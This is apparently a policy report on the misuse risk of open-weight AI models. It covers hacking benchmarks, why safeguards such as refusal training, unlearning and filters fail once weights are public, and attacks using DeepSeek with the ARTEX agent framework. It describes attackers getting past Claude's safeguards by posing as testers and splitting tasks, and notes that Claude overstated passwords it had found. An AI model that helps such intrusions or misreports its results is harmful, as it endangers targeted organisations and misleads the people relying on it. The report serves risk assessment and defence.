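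UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before open models catch up. Mythos Preview gave them about four months between its announcement and the arrival of GLM-5.3, and the selected security teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. But a fix protects users only once they install it, and Lee's Firefox test shows how an attacker can use the time before they do.

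### Why the lags differ

To carry out a long attack, a model needs hacking skills and must also remember what it has tried, change its plan after a failure and continue for hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry on with a long plan. Irregular thinks the strongest closed models' main advantage is reliability over long tasks rather than basic knowledge of security.

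Models also have different strengths, so GLM-5.2's apparent lag depends partly on which test a researcher chooses. In CAISI's July report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 per cent, but on ExploitBench Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Results on the same test also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in that report and 24 in the joint test two weeks later.

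Developers may also train their models to do well on popular public tests. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to well-known tests in a way that weakened its more general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the result of CAISI's private test makes the suspicion reasonable.

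The gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind Opus 4.6 and still score far below both newer models. For that reason, UK AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open models would match the latest jumps as quickly. GLM-5.3's result in Anthropic's test suggests that this open model matched Mythos Preview within months, at least at building exploits.

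### Too low or too high?

UK AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what the open models can do, because it did not tailor its prompts, tools or settings to each model. An attacker who has the weights can spend as long as necessary on that tailoring, and can also fine-tune the model for hacking.

A larger token budget can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can handle. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of about three hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. UK AISI repeated its short-task test with more tasks and 50 million tokens per task to check whether its own token limit had distorted the comparison. The open models still matched the same closed models.

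Price also affects how many tokens an attacker can afford. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro fell well short of the end on average. On easier tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, which gives V4-Pro a clear advantage for simple attacks on many targets.

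The lack of defenders in the simulations has the opposite effect, making every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company. Nobody knows whether open or closed models would lose more of their ability in a real attack. The tests are better for comparing models than for predicting how many real attacks would succeed.

### Biology and chemistry

The joint test of K3 covered only hacking, and UK AISI says its lag estimates provide no evidence about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models did.

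That test measured whether the model was willing to answer, not whether its answers were right. CAISI measured detail by counting relevant keywords, so wrong instructions could score as well as correct ones. The results therefore can't show whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a biological weapon.

General science tests give some indirect evidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, DeepSeek V4-Pro 90.4 and Mythos Preview 92.9. The gap on GPQA was already small in late 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored 83.8 per cent, compared with 86.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The gap was much larger on one set of hacking tasks, where K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent and GPT-5 solved 73.5. Open models seem to catch up sooner in answering science questions than in carrying out long technical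 tasks.

The strongest Chinese models therefore probably have basic scientific knowledge. However, someone trying to make a weapon would also need help choosing a workable method, noticing mistakes and working out why an experiment failed. Multiple-choice questions test little of this. Specialists could test it better by checking the model's advice on such problems, or researchers could compare how well people do in a laboratory with and without the model's help. A later section discusses a laboratory trial of this kind with beginners.

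The evidence on chemistry is weaker still. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers chemistry only as part of the general science questions. It has no separate test of dangerous chemistry, not even one that measures whether the model refuses to answer.

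## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A company that hosts a model can use several safeguards against misuse, from choosing the training data to closing the accounts of people who misuse the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control these safeguards on other people's computers, and the people who run the model can switch off or weaken most of them. The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This has worked in experiments on biology, but the evidence is weaker for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

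### The layers, one by one

Defence in depth means using several imperfect protections together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that one layer can catch what another misses. The layers below are in roughly the order a developer adds them.

Before training, a developer can remove material such as papers on how to make viruses more dangerous from the data. Publishing the weights doesn't add to what the model has learned, so this protection survives release, but other people can still supply the missing material later.

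**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can remove them cheaply. Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behaviour. A bank that adapts a model to its own paperwork could weaken the refusals without noticing.

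**Input and output filters** are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

**Monitoring.** A host can look for suspicious patterns across many requests, such as a customer who asks for the parts of an attack in separate conversations. The developer can't see requests to copies of the model running on other people's machines. Researchers are working on partial substitutes, such as watermarks that identify which model produced a text or which model another was derived from. But common changes to a model, such as compression and fine-tuning, can make current watermarks undetectable.

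**Account closure.** A host can check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break the rules. Nobody needs an account to run a downloaded model. The licence still applies, but a criminal can ignore it.

**Updates.** When a developer fixes a hosted model, every customer gets the fix. With public weights, the developer can only publish a better version and hope people switch to it, and anyone who prefers the flaw will keep the old version.

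**Withdrawal.** A developer can stop offering a hosted model, but it can't delete other people's copies of the weights.

A hosting provider that runs an open-weight model can restore filters, monitoring and account closure. Few people can run a model like Kimi K3 at home, so someone casually trying to misuse it will probably use a host and face whatever protections that host has chosen. A more determined person can look for a host with weak checks or rent machines to run the model themselves.

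An invented example shows how much the outer layers can contribute. Suppose 1,000 people ask a hosted model for dangerous help. Refusal training stops 80 per cent of the requests, filters stop 90 per cent of the rest, and monitoring stops half of what remains. The number of people who get an answer is:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10

If the same people download the model and run it without filters or monitoring, 200 get an answer. If they also remove the refusal training, all 1,000 do. In practice, more than 10 would get an answer from the hosted model, because a request worded cleverly enough to pass one layer is more likely to pass the next. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts can get past models' safeguards about half the time. But a host may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

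The count in the example includes both useful and useless answers. After release, how useful an answer is depends mostly on the knowledge in the model, so much of the research on protecting open-weight models concerns training data.

### Why a release can't be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Many of those downloads were probably automatic or repeated, but one remaining copy is enough to make more.

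Deleting a model from a hosting site still has some effect. Most people look for models on one or two well-known sites, so deletion makes a model harder to find and breaks software that fetches it automatically. Anyone who gets it elsewhere also risks getting altered files. Deletion probably works best on an obscure model that few people have copied, such as a derivative made for fraud. But the site has to find the model first, and Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to do this reliably among so many models.

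Deletion would be much less effective against a popular model. Copies of Qwen are on Alibaba's own download site, on hosting providers' servers and on private computers, and people have published more than 150,000 derivatives of it. Fewer people are likely to keep a spare copy of a very large model such as K3, whose 1.56 terabytes take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. The compressed weights of Alibaba's small Qwen4 model take less than half an hour at that speed.

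People can learn to do more with a model after its release, even though its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning on a few examples and letting a model reason for longer have both raised performance well above what developers advertised. A test before release can therefore understate what the same weights can do a year later. In that time, defenders can also fix flaws, and stronger models may make the old one less attractive to attackers. UK AISI is more concerned about the lasting danger, and says in a passage quoted by The Decoder that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

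The developer's best chance to find a problem is therefore before the weights are public. In a staged release, it first offers the model to a small group or through an API, watches how people use it, and can still change its plans. A developer can also let people run part of a model without giving them all of it, by keeping some of the weights on its own servers, tying the model to special hardware, or encrypting it. Keeping weights on the developer's servers slows the model down, because the user's computer has to keep exchanging data with them. The encryption methods that Casper and colleagues reviewed work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, and K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

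### Leaving dangerous material out

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of words of text. Developers find it hard to remove knowledge once the model has learned it. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Before pretraining, software checks each document and discards any it classifies as dangerous.

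Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's training data in several stages. O'Brien also co-wrote the later review. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, and the model knew much less about the subject as a result. It also resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

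However, the filter also threw away many harmless documents. This is hard to avoid when dangerous documents are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has 1 billion documents and 100,000 of them are dangerous. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

| | In the collection | Removed | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
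| Harmless | 999,900,000 | about 10 million | about 990 million |

About 99 per cent of the documents the filter removes are harmless, and it leaves 1,000 dangerous ones behind. A stricter filter would leave fewer but discard even more of the useful science. Researchers don't know whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. A developer may not find out that its filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

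Research so far suggests that filtering a whole area of science out of the training data gives lasting protection, while filtering out toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. Bengio and colleagues likewise think filtering is better at preventing complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. This is probably because a weapon requires many specific facts, while a model can put together an insult from ordinary words. Results are mixed even in biology, where OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

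A model might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. In some experiments, models combined information scattered across their training data to reach conclusions that weren't in any single document. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens with dangerous subjects in the largest models.

### Giving the knowledge back

The strongest objection to filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could answer questions about biological threats effectively when they gave it a text that contained the answer, such as a scientific paper. Many models can now search the web, so the user may not have to find the paper. On a hosted service, refusals and monitoring might still stop such a request, but people who run the model themselves can disable both.

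Filtering still has some use. It is easier to find the answer in a paper that someone has already chosen than to know which paper to look for, notice that it leaves out a step, or see that two papers contradict each other. Human experts find better answers on the web than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, so it is unclear whether filtering mostly stops beginners or only slows them down.

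### Hacking and programming

The International AI Safety Report uses programming to illustrate the conflict between safety and usefulness. Companies pay for models that write good code, and much of the same skill helps an attacker. To repair a flaw, a model has to understand how the program behaves when something goes wrong, which an attacker also needs to understand. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defence.

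Z.ai's experience suggests that programming and hacking skills grow together. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving the GLM-5.2 base model much more training on a wider range of tasks, and that the company said the model's hacking ability improved faster than expected. Some of that training may have involved security tasks, so the improvement didn't necessarily come from programming alone.

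Filtering the training data can still remove the most specialised material, such as worked examples of attacks, so the model would have to work out more for itself. But a capable model could presumably learn a lot about hacking from the right manual, as a capable programmer can.

### Making a model resist tampering

Other researchers accept that the model has learned something dangerous and try to make that knowledge hard to recover. "Unlearning" is further training that aims to remove a subject from a finished model. Tamper-resistant training aims to make the model harder to fine-tune for harm. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights so that it achieves less.

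Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but other researchers usually get past them much sooner. Casper and colleagues say that the best result confirmed by outside testers is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and that ordinary unlearning often fails within dozens. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. The defences that last longest also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

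Developers' results differ from outsiders' partly because developers train against a narrow set of attacks. A model that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another, and testers have no standard set of attacks. Unlearning also seems to often hide knowledge without removing it, since a model could hardly relearn a whole subject from 100 examples if that knowledge were gone. Filtering the training data lasts longer partly because a model that was never trained on the material has to learn it from scratch.

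Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on that scale can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Altering a model as large as K3 would cost more, and suitable training examples may be hard to find for some subjects. But only one person has to do the work, because others can then download the result. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

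Some researchers have tried training models on false information about dangerous procedures. This could mislead an attacker who can't check the answers, but the model may still answer correctly when a question is worded differently. The training can also cause errors on related subjects where the model should be accurate.

Filtering and unlearning can also support each other. Filtering alone could not stop O'Brien's model from using dangerous material that the testers supplied with the question, but adding some unlearning techniques did. That protection didn't survive tampering either. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make that harder.

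### What Chinese developers report

Casper and colleagues looked for descriptions of safeguards in the technical reports of ten popular open-weight model families from 2025. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Safety filtering of training data | Tests of the model after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1 to 3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
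| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1 to 3 sentences | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |

None of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace the model afterwards. The Chinese reports contained less about filtering than most of the American ones, but apart from OpenAI's tests the differences are small. The survey measured how much developers wrote about their safeguards, not how well those safeguards worked, and developers may have used some they didn't report. Some passages about filtering also concerned training after pretraining, when filtering may give less lasting protection.

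Government tests by CAISI suggest that the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 depend heavily on whether the user admits to bad intentions. The model refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and publicly known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits, each with up to 300 turns.

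CAISI compared GLM-5.2, running on CAISI's own servers, with American models that had their usual filters switched on. The comparison fairly reflects what each kind of user gets, but it doesn't show how Z.ai's refusal training by itself compares with that of the American developers. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, so its results show how easily someone could misuse the model without altering it.

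UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 between Moonshot's two release steps and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Four days later, Moonshot published the weights as planned. K3's modest hacking results may have made the release seem acceptable, but a staged release works as a safeguard only if the developer is willing to delay the last step.

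### Z.ai's review of GLM-5.3

Z.ai did plan such a delay, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after it opened the API so that it could do more safety work. According to My Big Plunge, a small news site, Z.ai had also worked with Chinese security teams to search 269 open-source projects using its security systems. After expert review, it counted 2,436 vulnerabilities, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. By the time of the announcement, Z.ai was notifying the projects and had made 53 of the findings public.

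Warning software developers before attackers get the model is useful, and the benefit lasts however people later modify the weights. But two weeks is a short time to fix more than 2,000 flaws, and the published figures don't show how many projects had a fix ready when the weights came out.

The review seems to have done less for the model's own safeguards. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their normal safeguards. Anthropic chose the tests, and it compared a whole hosted service with a model that people can run without any protections outside the model itself. But the result is consistent with CAISI's earlier finding about GLM-5.2. The exact percentage matters little for anyone prepared to alter the weights, because they can weaken the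 safeguards directly.

### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In autumn 2026, two Chinese developers said they had deliberately limited what their models learned about hacking. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, restricted the security training of its Hy4 model to finding and fixing software flaws. Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Companies also pay specialists to test their systems by attacking them and reporting what they find, so Hy4 may be less useful for that defensive work.

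Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. When Tencent released the model on 4 November, it said the weights and a report on the safety tests would follow, so outsiders could not yet check either claim.

Moonshot removed material about hacking from the data and practice tasks used in the later stages of K3.1 Pro's training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the restrictions.

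The restrictions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 81 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts would be:

1 − 0.19² = 96.4%

On that assumption, two attempts with the restricted model would be more effective than one with the unrestricted model. But K3.1 Pro might fail the same tasks every time, in which case the assumption is wrong. The restrictions might also matter more on harder tasks, since a test on which the unrestricted model scores over 90 per cent leaves little room to show a gap.

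The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* noted that nobody had independently verified the figures and that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. The release therefore probably increased the hacking ability available to the public. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the aim isn't very demanding, because Moonshot could release the world's best open-weight hacking model and still meet it.

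The timing of the filtering also matters, because K3.1 Pro is built on K3 and may still have whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. Further fine-tuning might bring that out. Anyone with enough hardware has been able to test this since Moonshot published the weights, but no outside test of the restrictions seems to have appeared. In a November Bloomberg article by Ding and Anderson, Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing such material "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect.

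### OpenAI's worst-case test

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss indefinitely, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Before publishing the weights the following month, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous others could make it. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

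Testing a model after deliberately tampering with its safeguards gives the developer a more realistic idea of the risk while it can still decide against release, because attackers who download the weights can modify them too. The test adds no protection to the model itself. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 left the refusal training in place, and the published accounts of Hy4 and K3.1 Pro describe tests of the finished models and don't mention deliberate tampering.

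OpenAI's test is limited too, because the company judged its own product and later attackers may have better methods, more time or more powerful tools. But a similar test could have shown Moonshot whether its filtering withstands fine-tuning, which the 81 per cent score does not show. Moonshot had both a restricted and an unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro, so it could have fine-tuned them on the same hacking tasks and compared them again. If a little training closed the 9.5-point gap, the filtering would offer hardly any protection against people willing to alter the model.

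## What harm has been traced to open weights, and would it have happened anyway?

Hackers have used DeepSeek's models in real attacks, including a large espionage campaign in October 2026. But the published evidence doesn't show whether the hackers downloaded the weights or used a hosted service, which DeepSeek could offer even if it kept the weights secret. In biology, a randomised trial in 2025 found no clear sign that language models helped beginners complete difficult laboratory work, though today's downloadable models are probably stronger than the ones tested.

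The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds beyond what would have happened without it. A count of crimes involving open models can't measure this, because some of the people who committed them would otherwise have used a closed model or an older open one, or done the work by hand.

### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first names a specific threat, such as criminals sending fraudulent emails to a bank's customers. The analyst then asks how common the threat is without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, work against it. The next step is to gather evidence of what open models add, such as more convincing emails or many more of them. Finally, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions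 behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to estimate the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many studies showed that a model could help with something harmful but did not check what a search engine already offered.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in a report to President Biden, comparing models with public weights to closed models and to other existing technology. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government keep collecting it. Some of the clearest harm at the time came from image generators, which people had used to make sexual images of children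 and of adults who hadn't consented.

In 2024 no open model could plan and carry out a long attack. The best open models are now Chinese and can sometimes complete a simulated one alone. Investigators also have real attacks to study now.

The method has a weakness when developers release models often. Suppose each new model leads to 3 per cent more successful attacks than the one before. Every release looks almost harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten of them the number of successful attacks has grown by:

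1.03¹⁰ − 1 = 34%

An analyst therefore needs to compare a new model both with the previous one and with a world in which developers had stopped publishing strong models some time ago.

### The October 2026 campaign

The best-known case involves Vapor Panda, an espionage group that the American security company CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021 and links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group combined DeepSeek with ARTEX, a program for automated attacks. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

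ARTEX is a hacking framework that works with a separate language model. It gives the model a way to run commands, a shared record of what it has discovered, and a planner that divides an attack into tasks for several AI agents, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A person chose Vapor Panda's targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points.

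Estimates of the damage vary because they count different things. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers went on to work inside the systems of nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports about 140 compromised organisations, based on CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70 per cent of the targets were broken into. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. Bot Mutiny (2026), in *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, points out that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

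CrowdStrike learned about the group's methods because the computer that controlled the attacks intermittently exposed its files to the internet by mistake. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from them. It probably identified DeepSeek from the files too, since a program like ARTEX needs settings that specify where to send requests and which model to use. CrowdStrike couldn't identify a second commercial model that the group used.

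### What the AI added

The agents mostly added speed. CrowdStrike told Kapko that hackers working by hand typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The agents could also try several routes into an organisation at once and switch when one failed. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that one operator with the agents could probably use a wider range of techniques against more targets than by hand.

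But forty times as many commands don't mean forty times as many break-ins, because many of the commands fail. The techniques were also familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a list of authentication keys stolen in 2022, which the victim had probably never replaced. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read emails. Replacing the keys would have stopped that step, whether a person or a model attempted it.

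Automated attacks are also easier to notice. Microsoft found that another Chinese-linked group, Storm-0940, caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins during one attempt to guess passwords with ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) also reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that future attack programs may be harder to notice. Noticing an attack only helps defenders who react in time, and Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

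Less capable attackers may gain more from AI than an established espionage group. An earlier series of ARTEX attacks targeted South Korean financial institutions, and CrowdStrike attributed it to what was probably one person in China. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes another lone attacker, who directed a DeepSeek-based agent through Telegram and exploited some flaws by hand. One person with an agent may now be able to run a campaign that used to need a team.

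### Did the attackers need public weights?

Vapor Panda would almost certainly have spied on foreign ministries without DeepSeek, because it had been active for years. It probably wouldn't have attacked so many organisations at once without some AI model. But it could have used DeepSeek through the company's own service, through another host, or by running the weights on computers it controlled.

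If the group used DeepSeek's own service, publishing the weights made no direct difference. DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account, as any closed developer could. If the group used another host or its own computers, public weights made that possible. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports only that the group may have reduced its costs by running models itself. CrowdStrike's summary refers to DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which doesn't establish how the group accessed DeepSeek either.

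Cost would be one reason to avoid an expensive closed model. In a single intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At an invented price of $0.40 per million tokens, that costs:

1,400 × $0.40 = $560

At $5 per million tokens, it costs $7,000. A spy agency could pay either price, though the difference adds up over 200 targets. Discounts for repeated input could lower both figures.

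ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says attackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards against hacking, while Western models take much more effort to misuse. Weak safeguards also help attackers who use DeepSeek's own service, so some of the harm comes from how DeepSeek trains and runs its models, and would continue if it stopped publishing weights.

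TeamT5 also found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. That is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of new orders or more staff. The finding covers several models, and the researchers couldn't always tell which one a group had used.

### The closed-model comparison

Anthropic had described a similar campaign using a closed model a year earlier, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 it detected a group, which it called GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security company doing legitimate tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per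 cent of the work, and said the group succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Lawfare describes this way of hacking as "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful".

Anthropic could see the requests. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. It also used what it learned to improve its detection of later attacks. DeepSeek could do none of this for a copy of its model running on a hacker's own machine. CrowdStrike warned Vapor Panda's victims, but its ability to do so depended on traces in their networks and on the group's carelessness.

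Anthropic's safeguards still failed at first, because Anthropic caught the group only after it had attacked its targets. Banned users can also come back. TeamT5 found that a group it calls Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Another Chinese-linked campaign used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro together, according to Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026).

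How much a closed account helps therefore depends on how long the attacker stays out. Suppose a group can attack 5 organisations a day by hand and 20 with AI, and that a closed developer takes 10 days to notice each new account. Over 30 days, the group would attack:

| Invented case | Calculation | Organisations attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 × 5 | 150 |
| Closed model, group never gets back in | 10 × 20 + 20 × 5 | 300 |
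| Closed model, group returns two days after each ban | 26 × 20 + 4 × 5 | 540 |
| Downloaded model | 30 × 20 | 600 |

The downloaded model adds 450 attacks compared with no AI. Compared with a closed model, it adds 300 if the ban works and only 60 if the group soon returns. The example assumes that the models are equally good. A stronger closed model could do more damage in the 10 days before the ban than a weaker open one does. An open model that refuses less could also do more damage than its test scores suggest.

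Like public weights, ARTEX cannot be recalled once people have copied it. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate. Even if no Chinese company released another model, attackers would still have ARTEX and the models they had already downloaded.

### Why few recorded cases prove little

Investigators cannot observe a model running on someone else's computer. They see its effects on a victim's network, where a command looks much the same whether a person, DeepSeek or Claude wrote it. They usually learn which model an attacker used only if the attacker leaves files exposed or uses a service whose operator monitors its use.

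The recorded cases fit this pattern. CrowdStrike found Vapor Panda's transcripts on an exposed computer. The researchers who discovered the campaign that used both Claude Code and DeepSeek found its files in an open directory. The Taiwanese firm CyCraft found a public shared drive containing thousands of screenshots from a Chinese seller of hacking software. The screenshots showed the seller using ChatGPT to work out how to read an employee's stolen Signal messages. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports.

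Running an open model locally can also hide its use from closed developers. OpenAI reported that hackers had asked its models for help setting up DeepSeek on their own systems, but OpenAI could not see what the hackers later asked DeepSeek.

Even dozens of attacks could leave no record. Suppose investigators manage to identify the model in 5 per cent of the attacks that use it. The chance that they identify it in none of 58 attacks is:

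0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5%

So a lack of recorded cases would be weak evidence that there weren't a few dozen attacks, but good evidence that there weren't thousands. TeamT5 hadn't recorded any attack with Kimi K3 when it spoke to Bloomberg. It thinks K3 costs too much for hackers to run, which is plausible given the machines K3 needs, but attacks may also have gone unidentified.

Missing evidence can also lead to overestimates. Investigators pay more attention to attacks that involve AI, and security companies have products to sell. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month ended. Attackers were probably using agents more, but CrowdStrike may also have become better at recognising them. Its count doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

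### A laboratory trial with beginners

There is no comparable public record of attackers using an open-weight model to develop a biological weapon, so the best evidence comes from an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. About half, chosen at random, could use language models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

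In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the group without. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

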